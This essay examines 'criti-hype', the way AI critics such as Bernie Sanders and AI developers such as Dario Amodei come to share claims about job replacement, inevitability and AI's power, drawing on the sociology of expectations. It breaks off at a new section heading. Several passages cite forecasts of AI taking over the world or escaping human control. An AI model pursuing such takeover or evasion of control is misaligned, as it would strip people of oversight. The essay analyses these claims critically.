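# How AI critics and AI developers come to share the same assumptions about what AI can do

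## The shared claims and the people who make them

The companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) and many of the people who campaign against them want opposite things, but they often describe the technology in the same terms. Both may believe that AI will take over most human work, that nobody can stop it, or that it will soon be able to outwit and overpower people. Scholars of technology call criticism that adopts a promoter's exaggerations "criti-hype". But an opponent can also agree with a company because the company is right, and it is hard to tell the two cases apart.

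Two statements from early 2026 are typical. In January, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay on the risks of AI. He wrote that within a few years AI could be "better than humans at essentially everything." In a speech on February 25, Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, read those words to his colleagues as one reason to ban new AI data centers (Congressional Record, 2026).

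Amodei and Sanders both forecast that machines will soon outdo people at nearly all work. Amodei thinks humanity's odds are good and wants rules "as simple as possible," while Sanders wants to halt construction. Sanders also states the forecast more firmly. Amodei's sentence begins "If the exponential continues—which is not certain," but Sanders's version drops that condition and says recent breakthroughs have made the matter clear.

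Sanders also changed the meaning of Amodei's description of AI as a "general labor substitute for humans" by quoting it as proof of what AI leaders intend: "their goal is to replace workers." He used the sentence the same way in *Artificial intelligence is coming for the working class. We must fight back*, an opinion piece for Fox News. Amodei was describing what the technology does, not saying that he wanted it. The charter of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is better evidence of a goal, since it commits the company to trying to build systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work." Sanders quoted those words too, but he called building such systems the company's mission, whereas the charter says the mission is to ensure that they benefit all of humanity. He also cited outside researchers and said that the executives were "perhaps" exaggerating.

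### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, introduced the word "criti-hype" in a 2021 online post, *You're Doing It Wrong*. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, define it as criticism that "both needs and feeds on hype." On their account, Vinsel was objecting to critics who exaggerate what a technology can do and so make its dangers look larger. His example was research on online disinformation. Some researchers accept the platforms' marketing claim that recommendation algorithms can steer what people buy and how they vote, and then condemn the steering. Raji and colleagues reply that the algorithms can do little of either. Even Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy notorious for profiling voters with Facebook data, did "barely better than chance" when it assigned personality scores to individuals.

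Raji and colleagues then extend this criticism to AI policy in general, where they think critics skip the question of whether a system works at all. People who audit hiring software, for instance, mostly check that it selects candidates from protected groups at no less than 80 percent of the rate for everyone else. They rarely check whether it can pick good employees. Raji and colleagues use the term "wishful worries" for fears that could come true only if the product worked as advertised.

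*To Be, Or Not To Be?* (Sharma, 2024) gives the clearest example of the practical harm these shared claims can do. It discusses how to regulate what Sharma calls "impossible AI", systems said to do what no system could, such as detect criminality from a face. Senator Jeff Merkley had warned that emotion-recognition software would let governments spot dissidents in public with extreme accuracy. A law that responded to this fear might ban police from using the software at protests. But it would not protect job applicants whom employers screen with the same software, and vendors could treat the law as an endorsement of their product. Sharma prefers the argument that European campaigners made about the EU's AI Act, that the science behind the product is bad.

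Both papers deal mostly with narrow products. Raji and colleagues drew their taxonomy from 283 failures between 2012 and 2021, and their examples include a fraud detector in Michigan that falsely flagged more than 20,000 people. Applying that verdict to the general-purpose models of 2026 would require checking it again. In 2022, Raji and colleagues wrote that calling loss of control over AI a distant concern was uncontroversial, but it is certainly controversial now. Anyone who accuses a critic of criti-hype has to show that the assumptions critics share with developers exaggerate what AI can do today.

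Vinsel also objects to how critical scholars choose their subjects, a complaint that holds even where the technology works. In *Start Where the Pain Is* (Critical Studies of Education & Technology), Neil Selwyn, who studies education technology at Monash University, summarizes Vinsel's argument that these scholars chase whatever companies have just announced, though few people use it, and neglect the dull software and ordinary hardship that hurt people today. Selwyn recognizes the temptation in his own field, where critics write about classroom emotion detection that hardly any schools have bought. He allows that there may be value in catching a threat early, but doubts that scathing articles are what kept those products out of schools.

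### Three claims, separately held

The *job replacement claim* is that AI will eliminate most workers' jobs. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, has predicted that most white-collar work will be fully automated within 12 to 18 months. Sanders repeats the figure, and told Fox News readers that if they have a job, there is "a good chance" AI will take it.

The *inevitability claim* is that nobody can stop, slow or redirect AI. At Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia testified that the AI genie was already out of the bottle, and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of those hearings, also describes how Senator Richard Blumenthal went from believing AI was inevitable to concluding that a pause was unfeasible. Amodei told an interviewer in May 2026 that much in AI feels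 like "kind of an unstoppable object," Fortune (2026) reported. Campaigners have the most reason to reject this claim, because calling for a pause makes sense only if a pause is possible, and Sanders does reject it. The claim also has a weaker and a stronger form. Amodei calls humanity's passage through this period "turbulent and inevitable" but rejects the idea that doom is inevitable, which he thinks is both false and self-fulfilling.

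The *power claim* is that AI can, or soon will, persuade, outthink or overpower people on a large scale. Amodei imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and judges that it would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) reports that Sanders told the Senate in early December 2026 that there was "a real possibility that AI could escape human control." A few weeks earlier, Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, wrote that he could hardly imagine humanity keeping control of a system a thousand times smarter than people. Vinsel's disinformation case is a milder example, in which the worry is persuasion.

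### What a model can do and what happens to the job

"Better than humans at essentially everything" is a capability claim, which describes what a system can do when someone tests it. "AI will replace workers" is an effect claim, which describes what happens to jobs, output or society once people use AI. A test can go a long way toward settling a capability claim, but an effect claim also depends on what happens after the test. Even if a model passes a test of drafting contracts, whether lawyers lose their jobs depends on whether it drafts them reliably for real clients, whether law firms buy it and rearrange their work around it, what the partners do with the hours they save, and whether clients respond to lower prices by ordering more contracts.

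People who argue about AI often disagree about its effect on jobs, and they can do so even when they agree on how good the models are. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks down speakers' opinions on AI risk into chains of cause and effect. In one group of arguments, AI takes over tasks but the role remains, while in a rival group AI becomes a substitute workforce.

Both views have come from within Anthropic. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained*, contrasts Amodei's May 2025 warning that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years with a July 2026 essay by Peter McCrory, the company's head of economics, who saw no material rise in US unemployment from AI. McCrory attributes this to the models' "stubbornly jagged" abilities. No occupation in the Labor Department's catalogue consists entirely of tasks that Claude handles, so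 somebody still has to do the rest and catch the errors.

Amodei's own position on AI and jobs has changed, so an opponent who quotes him is choosing among several views. In May 2026 he invoked the Jevons paradox, the nineteenth-century observation that using a resource more efficiently can raise total demand for it, and suggested that when AI does 90 percent of a job, people do more of the other 10 percent. By June he was warning again of lasting job loss.

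Low unemployment is poor evidence that AI models are weak, because any step between a model's capability and its effect on jobs could be delaying layoffs. Some skeptics still treat the absence of layoffs as proof of weakness, which reverses the mistake of inferring an effect from a capability.

### More than two sides

The parties to the argument include developers, meaning the companies that build the leading models and the people who speak for them, as well as safety advocates and present-harm critics. Safety advocates worry mainly about catastrophe or loss of control from very capable AI. Present-harm critics worry mainly about damage AI already does, such as bias, surveillance, bad working conditions and unreliable products. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026), a typical statement of the present-harm position, contrasts tangible harms with "speculative fantasies of an omnipotent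 AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a system as able as a person in every area).

A fourth group expects AI to spread slowly, as earlier technologies did. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), those who draw on the industrial revolutions argue that machines displaced some workers, but new industries appeared and the gains outweighed the losses. They expect most people to learn to do an AI-assisted version of their present job. The paper cites the computer scientist Yann LeCun, among others, so the group overlaps with the industry's optimists.

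Alliances in the AI debate change with the question, so it doesn't have two fixed sides. *The "public debate" about AI is confusing for the general public*, a 2023 post on LessWrong, where many safety advocates write, divides participants into boosters, doomers and realists. Doomers and realists agree that AI carries serious risks that boosters play down. Realists and boosters agree that extinction should not be a big worry at present. Boosters and doomers agree that progress is very fast and that something like AGI may be only years away. At the Munk Debate on AI and existential risk, LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued on the same team for different reasons. LeCun thought the problems were solvable, while Mitchell doubted that AI could pose such a threat in the near term.

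The charge of criti-hype is aimed at the agreement between boosters and doomers. Raji and colleagues make it directly, arguing that anyone who fears AI will work too well must first assume that it works. The division into three camps is a simplification. Commenters under the post pointed out that Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind fit none of the three, since they say that AI could be catastrophic and build it anyway. They added that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who argued the doomers' side at the Munk Debate, also worries about concentrated power.

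Politicians fit none of the camps neatly. In *The real AI threat is the bubble not the apocalypse*, Scherer complains that policymakers of every party assume AI will transform the economy. Scherer writes that those who object to its effects on children or the electric grid "are critics, not skeptics," and thinks they are missing the danger of a financial bubble.

### Four ways to share a premise

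Some critics take their assumptions about AI from the people who develop it. The American Bazaar reported that Sanders said he disagrees with Elon Musk on everything but that Musk is "not a dumb guy," and then cited Musk's prediction that work will become optional. Relying on executives is reasonable in that they see unreleased systems and internal results, but they also have products to sell and investors to impress. Repeating their claims adds no evidence, so when Musk and Sanders both say that robots will do everything, it counts as only one forecast.

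Safety advocates sometimes borrow from AI developers too. The forum post *Against credulous AI hype* criticizes how Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who covers AI risk, read Anthropic's announcement of its Mythos model. Wiblin had treated the company's rapidly growing revenue as a good proxy for how useful its models had become, and the post objects that hype was taking the place of analysis. The proxy has some value because revenue reflects what buyers choose to pay for, but it measures sales and only indirectly what a model can do.

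Others reach the premise independently. The usual argument for the power claim is that an AI pursuing almost any goal would find power useful. Amodei dates this argument to at least 20 years ago, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed, so safety advocates cannot have taken it from those companies' marketing. Amodei himself thinks its strong form mistakes a vague conceptual argument for proof. The economist Daron Acemoglu gives the job claim limited independent support. He expects AI as companies now develop and deploy it to worsen job losses and wages, but he holds that a different design could complement workers.

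A third possibility is to grant the premise for the sake of argument. In February, Sanders asked what happens to the workers who lose their jobs "if OpenAI is successful." A person can think a company should answer that question without believing the forecast. In his December speech, he similarly said that the experts' fears might prove misplaced but that he would "rather be safe than sorry." These arguments are hard to fault until people leave out the "if" when they repeat them, as happened to Amodei's.

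Finally, people *use* a premise because it wins support. Sharma concedes that criti-hype may well move public opinion, and perhaps government, but argues that it leads to bad rules. *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency* (Curi, 2026) reports that the senator is building a political strategy around human survival and a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human intellect. A Politico poll that Giella cites found that about two in three Americans see at least a moderate risk of advanced AI destroying humanity. The premise could also affect policy, since Sanders will have a Senate majority behind him when he tries again in January, according to *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026). None of this makes him insincere, because he can believe the premise and also notice that it polls well.

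Knowing how someone came to believe a premise does not settle whether it is true, because Musk could be both self-interested and right. Even a true claim may serve one party better than another when both accept it. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) makes that point about mass unemployment. As long as people treat AI as a force of nature, the fear of unemployment helps the companies that sell AI and the employers who gain when frightened workers accept low pay. A false claim, meanwhile, might lead to a worthwhile safeguard. Each shared claim therefore raises three separate questions: where it came from, whether it is true, and what changes when opponents and promoters both believe it.

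## Explanations of how opponents and promoters come to agree

Sociologists were studying this kind of agreement long before today's AI companies existed, in a field called the sociology of expectations. The field looks at how statements about a future technology change what people do in the present. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) introduced it in a journal editorial. Its central idea is that a promise can help make itself come true. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), a paper on how AI companies write about AGI, explains that promising a technology attracts investment, talent and legitimacy to it, which make it more likely to arrive. *A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) adds that promises matter most before a product reaches the market, when nobody can yet show that it is useful and investors have to keep funding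 it.

Harro van Lente, one of Borup's coauthors, and the Dutch sociologist Arie Rip had already described how a promise, once enough people repeat it, tends to become a requirement that others have to plan around whether or not they like it. The usual example is Moore's Law, the forecast that the number of transistors on a chip will keep doubling every couple of years. In *If and Then*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007) notes that the computer industry used the forecast as a roadmap and so made it roughly true for some decades. A chipmaker that doubted the forecast still had to keep up, because its rivals and customers had scheduled their own products around the next doubling.

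Opponents have to plan too. A union may think that chatbots do its members' work badly. But if employers are leaving posts empty because they expect software to fill them, the union has to bargain over AI, and its leaflets will warn that AI is coming for people's jobs. The union can sound like the developers without having been fooled, because employers are already making spending decisions based on the developers' promise. This is the most charitable explanation of shared premises, though it explains how a promise gains support better than why one comes true and another fails. Investment bought faster chips, for example, but no amount of it will produce software that can read criminality from a face.

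### How a claim crosses over

Users can judge the chatbots now on sale, so Brown and Michael's point now applies mainly to models that nobody outside the companies has used. Developers have a great advantage in arguing about those models, because their staff may work with one for months before outsiders can test what they hear about it. The sociologist Stephen Hilgartner and colleagues use the term "vanguard vision" for the future that the people closest to a technology present with authority. *The Compulsory Imaginary* describes the vanguard as claiming both to be ahead of everyone else and to have the right to say which futures are possible.

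Much of what the public hears about AI's abilities is hearsay. In March 2025 the journalist Max Read collected some examples in his newsletter, Read Max. Ezra Klein of the New York Times had written that person after person was telling him AGI was close. Partygoers had twice in a month asked his colleague Kevin Roose if he was "feeling the AGI." Read complained that insiders had been saying such things for years and had little credibility left about when AGI would arrive. Klein's interview with Ben Buchanan, who had advised President Biden on AI, still ran under the headline "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming," and its readers picked up a premise whose evidence they could not check.

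The term "AGI" makes agreement easier because people use it for dozens of different things. A senator who fears AGI and an executive who promises it may agree only on the abbreviation. Read's list of meanings runs from a machine apocalypse to software that does office email. He says one of the few definitions anyone could check was in a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft, under which OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems could earn its earliest investors the maximum profits they were due, about $100 billion.

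Nordmann offered another explanation, based on how people word forecasts. He was writing about ethicists who debated in the 2000s whether people should use nanotechnology to enhance their bodies and minds. A speaker would begin a sentence with "if this becomes possible," name a consequence that needed immediate attention, and end by treating the possibility as a fact. His clearest example concerns aging. It is fair to say that if we could conquer aging, we would have to ask whether withholding the cure was like murder. But people shortened this into the accusation that anyone who doubts the research is complicit in murder, however unlikely the research is to succeed.

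Trend lines make it easier to mistake a conditional forecast for a prediction. Participants at a workshop on brain–computer interfaces heard that paralyzed patients with implants could spell out words at 40 bits a minute, up from 2 in 2002. The draft minutes suggested that at a similar rate of progress, patients might match the speed of natural speech by 2020. The minutes neither claimed that the rate would hold nor questioned it. Nordmann thinks readers who know Moore's Law will assume that it will.

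Nordmann criticizes both sides. Opponents who write at length about why humanity should refuse a technology take on the burden of arguing against it, and so make its arrival more believable. He calls such debates "future friendly" even when the participants reject the future with moral outrage. Sanders did much the same when he dropped the condition from Amodei's forecast. Nordmann proposes examining the "if" first. He says publics and politicians did this with global warming, satisfying themselves that the trend was real before they argued about what to do.

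One of Nordmann's examples has aged badly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had written that anyone who pictures 2050 without human-level AI is making a big assumption, and that people should therefore consider the possibility of intelligent machines within 50 years. Nordmann called the prospect incredible and objected that Bostrom had moved from "we cannot rule it out" to "we must prepare for it." His objection to the logic was fair, but he was also judging which futures deserved any thought, and Bostrom's request to consider this one now looks modest. Grunwald, a German philosopher of technology who answered Nordmann, gives a better rule for AI. He accepts speculation about future technology as long as people make clear what kind of knowledge it rests on.

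People also spread a claim by attacking it. In *How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype* (Hendrix, 2026), the political scientist Jascha Bareis, one of three interviewees from a group that studies hype, said that whoever criticizes a sensational claim is "also staging it" and is using up attention that older and duller problems need. The interview itself opens with a recording of Elon Musk predicting AI smarter than any human by the end of the year. Bareis said the group is still working out how to criticize hype without spreading it, and he offered no measurements of the effect. The effect also doesn't show that critics come to agree with promoters, because a person who rebuts Musk has not accepted his forecast. Any agreement would have to form among listeners, who hear the forecast from both promoters and critics but hear the objections only from critics.

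Some dangers get more attention than others. Raji and colleagues took the phrase "wishful worries" from the historian David Brock, who used it in 2019 for problems that people would be lucky to have. The fear of a machine too clever to control is a wishful worry if the machine is not very clever, and it flatters everyone involved, including the manufacturer. *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin*, a 2023 essay in New Lines Magazine, makes a similar point about headlines. A program that turns plain English into working code was astonishing, but stories that sound like science fiction get more attention.

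That competition can produce agreement even if nobody changes their mind. In spring 2023 a nonprofit called the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking developers to pause the training of advanced AI systems for six months. Within days Time magazine ran an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about AI for many years, saying that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. It is harder to write a headline about someone who thinks AI is moderately useful and moderately harmful. When editors prefer the boldest promoters and opponents, readers mostly hear from two groups who agree that the machines are extremely powerful.

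Hong (2024), in *Strategic misrecognition and speculative rituals in generative AI*, blames this agreement on one question, whether the software is *really* intelligent. In Hong's view, public life around AI has become a series of staged tests of that question. An AI-generated picture won an art prize at a local fair, humanoid robots gave a press conference at a United Nations event, and a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, claimed in 2022 that the company's chatbot was sentient. Each episode invited people to judge from the output what was going on inside the machine, and left them less time to ask who owned it or what it was for.

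Hong thinks the question also determines what counts as proof. Some police forces and courts use software to predict who will commit crimes, although researchers doubt that anyone can define criminal risk well enough to predict it. Once the software has a single accuracy score, people argue instead about whether it beats the average human. OpenAI made a similar comparison when it announced that GPT-4 had scored in the 90th percentile on the bar exam. In an independent evaluation, Eric Martínez later found that the company had not specified how it estimated the percentile, which seemed to be based on a skewed set of human scores.

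Hong argues that the realness question joins the two camps. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen insists that AI will "save the world," while the signatories of the 2023 letter wanted to pause it, but Hong says both take for granted that existing systems lead directly to AGI. This is true of many of them. Hong goes too far in adding that both think today's industry leaders must keep building at their own discretion, because the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not stop. Hong's claim that these systems have no direct path to general ability relies on work from 2022 and 2023, and it has become much harder to defend as the models have improved. The point about crowding out does not depend on that claim, because senators who spend an hour on machine consciousness have an hour less for hiring software, however able the machines may be.

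### Warnings as marketing

A blunter explanation is that the companies benefit from being feared. The journalist Joseph Bernstein made this argument about Facebook when commentators were blaming Cambridge Analytica for Brexit and Donald Trump's 2016 victory. He said their alarm helped Facebook sell advertising, since no advertiser could ask for more than "a machine that can persuade anyone of anything." In April 2023 Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes about panics over technology, applied the argument to OpenAI in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook*. At the time, Sam Altman was telling interviewers that the bad outcome of AI was "lights out for all of us." She quotes the columnist Brian Merchant, who argued that a company need not worry about scaring off customers when it is selling "the fearsome power that your service promises."

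Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist who used to work on Google's Ethical AI team, make the argument at book length in *The AI Con* (2025). They begin at a Senate forum in late 2023, where Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, asked everyone in the room for their "p(doom)," the probability that AI brings catastrophe. The answers ran from 0 to 90 percent. Bender and Hanna say that these numbers are fantasy presented as statistics, and that they appeal to powerful people who want to see themselves as saving humanity. Meanwhile, Detroit police had arrested Robert Williams in front of his two young daughters because a face-recognition search wrongly matched his driver's license photo to a thief. Another false match led to the arrest of Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant and began having contractions in custody. A later chapter, whose title ends "Why None of That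 Makes Sense," discusses doomers and boosters.

This argument is strongest when it does not depend on whether executives mean what they say. A catastrophe in the 2030s costs a company nothing this year, whereas a wrongful arrest based on face recognition can lead to a lawsuit or a canceled contract. The usual remedy proposed for the catastrophe is more research by people who understand the models, many of whom work for the companies. Forecasting extinction also implies that AI will become enormously capable. So an executive who sincerely warns about extinction and says little about face recognition helps the company as much as a cynical one does. The New Lines writer allows that such warnings may be sincere, noting that Musk and Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur, kept their names in the press by sounding the alarm, but "they might actually believe it, too."

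Venture capital adds to the pressure because investors expect a few startups to succeed on a vast scale, so founders have to offer that prospect. Hong describes how OpenAI rushed ChatGPT out in late 2022 to get ahead of its competitors, sent its leaders around the world for months to meet heads of state, and in early 2024 arranged a share sale that valued the company at $80 billion. The leaders talked about danger on that tour. But ChatGPT was also very popular, and events would have looked the same if investors had cared only about its popularity.

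Weiss-Blatt extends the charge to people who have no AI to sell. She says some warners have made panic their product, and names Yudkowsky and Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology. She also says Musk's foundation supplied 3.5 million of the Future of Life Institute's 4 million euros in 2021. It is reasonable to want to know this, but people who write books against hype also earn money from their position, and a rule that discredited everyone with an income at stake would leave few people to listen to. The accusation has also been useful to the industry. Among the people Weiss-Blatt quotes against the open letter and Yudkowsky are Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and another Meta employee, who said the leading providers were already taking safety very seriously.

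### The case that the agreement is sound

If fear sold AI, one would expect the people who sell it to spread fear. A freelance journalist tested this in a late 2024 essay in The Obsolete Newsletter, and reposted it on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many safety advocates write. Nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were then technology firms, and the journalist found that only Elon Musk, among their current leaders, said explicitly that AI might end humanity. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had called the fear "more hysterical" than valid. Jeff Bezos of Amazon thought it overhyped, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, whose chips train most large models, told a reporter that AI was "no different than how microwaves work." Larry Page, the Google cofounder, reportedly accepts that AI could replace humanity and does not mind, and in private he has called efforts to prevent it "speciesist."

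An executive who warned about AI purely for publicity would be taking a considerable risk, because legislators who believe a warning may act on it. In 2014 Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting, hoping to get him to tone down his warnings, because he did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do the world harm. In 2024 California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have imposed binding safety rules on developers of the largest models. Google, OpenAI and Meta fought the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. More recently, Sanders has quoted Amodei to argue for a ban on new data centers.

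But Huang, Bezos and Zuckerberg had other things to sell, while OpenAI for years had little to sell except its prospects. Altman's record can support the cynical reading. In February 2015, months before he helped to found the company, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity." In November 2023 he told an interviewer, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." An essay he published in September 2024 did not mention extinction. One commenter on the forum thought Altman seemed to have used fear to win support for OpenAI and dropped it once emphasizing safety was no longer useful.

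The journalist agreed that OpenAI had probably gained more from the fear than anyone, but guessed that Altman meant what he wrote in 2015, a year after Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* appeared. In this view, he softened his tone later under pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators. The dates fit both this explanation and the cynical one. Amodei's record is harder to explain cynically. He too sounded more optimistic in 2024, when he published an essay on how well things could go, and the journalist saw this as part of the same pattern. But in January 2026, when Anthropic was much bigger and had little need for the attention, he again warned at length about AI.

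Other prominent people who warn about AI have no product to sell. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, the method behind current AI, kept away from the big technology companies. He and Geoffrey Hinton, another deep learning pioneer, are the two most-cited researchers in the field, and both are worried, though LeCun, also among the most cited, is not. The journalist relied on their standing a little too much in writing that "the top researchers in the field" say nobody can yet control a superintelligence. A commenter pointed out that the paper cited for this had 24 authors, including a psychologist and a medieval historian.

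The complaint that warnings are marketing is much stronger against forecasts than against claims about products that outsiders can test. When an executive describes an unreleased model, listeners have only the executive's word, so it makes sense to ask what the executive gains by making the claim. Once the model is on sale, anyone can have it draft a contract and judge the result, whatever the seller's motives.

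Skeptics have also been wrong about what AI could do. In December 2024 the technology columnist Casey Newton published "The phony comforts of AI skepticism," which criticized people who think that AI "is fake and sucks." He saw an enormous gap between critics who post about AI and critics who work on it. He wrote that the first group focused on what AI does worst while practitioners were improving what it does best. Read wrote his newsletter partly in response, and he thought that Newton, Klein and the forecaster Nate Silver were vague about whom they were attacking. Newton named only one skeptic, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, and conceded that Marcus does not quite say that AI is fake.

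Newton has been closer to right about capability. Read granted that the models had become more reliable and that he used them himself, but he also wrote that evidence was growing that improvement was slowing, and it has since sped up. Read's argument about how talk of AGI affects people holds up better. He complained that the term "AGI" reduces a long, uneven process to a single event, so that everyone waits for a deadline and can only prepare for it. The idea that people can only prepare is another form of the inevitability claim, and it can be wrong however good the models become.

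A self-described Luddite replied under Read's post that the technology was obviously real, but called fake an industry whose finances assumed that chatbots would turn into AGI. The reader also objected, among other things, that owners would capture whatever productivity AI brought. Newton's column does not address that objection, and someone can hold it while agreeing with every developer about what the models can do.

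### What each explanation predicts

Silver complained in January 2025 that the American left was ignoring AI. As an example, he said that Sanders had tweeted about it only once, in passing. Thirteen months later, Sanders was reading Amodei's words to the Senate. Over those months, executives kept making dramatic forecasts and the models got much better, so it is unclear from the timing alone whether Sanders took his new view from the executives or formed it independently.

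If critics borrow their premises from developers, it should be possible to trace a percentage in a speech or campaign leaflet back to an executive's interview or a company's report, perhaps through a newspaper and a think tank. Several critics should turn out to have made the same mistakes, such as leaving out the same condition or turning the same range into a single number. Critics should also lower their figure when the company does. Amodei softened his message on jobs in May 2026 and hardened it again in June. A critic who depends on him should have done the same, while a critic with separate evidence had no reason to change. This test works only when a company changes its message without publishing new evidence, because new evidence should also change an independent critic's view.

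If critics reached their assumptions independently, they should be able to point to evidence the companies did not supply, such as payroll records, trials run by outside researchers, or arguments published before the companies existed. Their forecasts should also come true more often than those of people who rejected the assumptions. Accuracy alone does not prove independence, because a forecast borrowed from a company will also be accurate if the company was right. A critic may also reach a false conclusion independently.

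The other mechanisms can operate alongside either of these, and they leave different traces.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A repeated promise forces others to plan around it | Opponents take up the claim after employers, investors or governments have acted on it, and some of them privately doubt it | Opponents take it up before anyone has acted |
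| Only developers see new models | Agreement is widest about unreleased models and narrows once outsiders can test them | Agreement is just as wide about models on sale |
| "If" turns into "when" | Conditions in the original statement disappear as people quote it | Critics usually keep the conditions |
| Attention goes to dramatic dangers | Bold claims get more coverage than cautious ones with equally good evidence | Coverage follows the evidence |
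| The question of "real" intelligence crowds out others | Hearings and news reports spend more time on what AI is than on particular products | Time spent on one subject does not reduce time spent on the other |
| Companies use warnings as marketing | Executives warn most when they are raising money and least when a bill is close to passing | Executives keep warning when it costs them sales or invites regulation |

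## Studies of company texts and news coverage

If critics borrow their premises from developers, those premises should appear in what developers publish and in the newspapers where critics read about AI. Researchers have studied both kinds of text using two methods. In discourse analysis, they read a few texts closely to find their underlying assumptions. In content analysis, they use fixed rules to count features of many texts, such as who gets quoted. Close readers can notice an assumption that nobody states, though a second reader might not find it there. Counts are easier to check, but researchers who rely on them can miss the assumption altogether.

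### What the companies write

*The Compulsory Imaginary*, by Emilio Barkett of Columbia University, examines only two texts. Altman's *The Intelligence Age*, published in September 2024, is about 1,000 words on coming prosperity. Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* came out a few weeks later and is about ten times as long. Barkett chose them because both were essays for the general public by the heads of rival companies, which had good reason to sound different. Barkett describes Altman as writing like a prophet and Amodei like a scientist, but finds the same four moves in both essays.

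The first move is to disown hype before engaging in it. Amodei says he usually avoids writing about AI's benefits because executives who do so can sound like propagandists, or like "a prophet leading their people to salvation." He then predicts that AI could double the human lifespan and cure most mental illness. The second move is to present AGI as the next stage of history. Altman traces a line from the Stone Age through the Agricultural and Industrial Ages to a coming Intelligence Age, and he sums up decades of competing research and heavy investment as "deep learning worked." Third, both men concede that there are risks without changing their forecasts. Finally, neither mentions revenue, investors or competitors, and both use "we" sometimes for humanity and sometimes for the company, which makes the company seem necessary to everyone's future.

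The second move is a version of the inevitability claim, and Barkett's evidence for it from Altman's essay is better than the evidence from Amodei's. When Amodei writes that humanity was "already headed" somewhere, he means toward democracy and the rule of law, which he thinks AI could bring sooner. Someone could agree with him and still doubt that AGI will arrive. Altman's essay does not make the job replacement claim. He writes that most jobs will change "more slowly than most people think," so forecasts of mass unemployment that autumn did not come from him. Barkett counts this reassurance as an example of brushing a risk aside.

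Barkett argues that the resemblance comes from the two companies' shared position, since both are building a risky technology under public scrutiny and with few rules. Two essays aren't enough to separate that explanation from imitation, as Barkett partly accepts. A comparison group would help, because an enthusiastic academic with no financial stake in AI might also start with the Stone Age.

Barkett distinguishes real concessions from empty ones by asking whether they narrow the claims that follow. Barkett thinks Amodei's opening remarks fail this test. But Amodei also lists five things that would hold back progress however intelligent the machines became, including the slowness of physical experiments and the need for data. Barkett calls this a real attempt to set limits, and that part of the essay seems to pass the same test.

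Zhang, Blodgett and Markl (2026) studied advertising in *A natural language interface for everyday life*. They collected as much as they could from the websites where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta describe their models, focusing on models released in 2024 and 2025. Each of them read a different part of the material and took notes, and they worked out an interpretation together in weekly meetings.

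Anthropic's site offered help with practicing a sales pitch, fixing a wedding website or planning a month of meals, with a new suggestion every few seconds. On a ChatGPT page, a request for a yoga mat that won't slip scrolled past with a request to explain nostalgia to a kindergartener. No single standard defines what it means to do all these tasks well, but listing them together suggests that they are one kind of thing, a capability that a customer can rent. Tables of test scores have a similar effect. A high school math contest and a test of writing correct code can appear in the same table because each produces a number.

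Zhang and colleagues trace this way of talking to employers, who already described workers as bundles of skills. In earlier research on workplace language, Urciuoli noted that "listening," "Photoshop" and "French" could all count as skills. On this account, AI companies adopted a vocabulary that managers, schools and job seekers already used, which is one reason the companies' claims sound plausible.

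Zhang and colleagues therefore argue that correcting the companies' claims is not enough. The usual response to an exaggerated claim is to test the model and publish the disappointing result. They consider this useful groundwork, but think it does not challenge how the companies divide up the world. Someone who shows that a chatbot teaches badly has already granted that teaching is a task for a product, without asking who should decide how a school works, and the next version may teach better. Companies can also use the criticism in their marketing. Anthropic's page for schools and universities promises that Claude will foster critical thinking, which teachers say chatbots destroy. Zhang and colleagues would rather see people organize at work, where they can argue about their own conditions.

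Both sides of the argument about jobs assume that a job is a list of tasks. Peter McCrory reassures people by counting the tasks in each occupation that Claude cannot handle, and an alarmed opponent counts the ones it can. Neither side draws attention to this assumption, and a researcher who only checks their statements for accuracy would miss it.

The argument is a weaker reason to care less about accuracy. A translator deciding whether to retrain needs to know how well the software translates. Zhang and colleagues also don't set aside the question of what is true as completely as they say. Near the end they treat AGI as "categorically impossible" without arguing for it. If they are wrong, a union that took their advice could spend years preparing for weaker machines than it has to face.

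### Posts about the firing of Sam Altman

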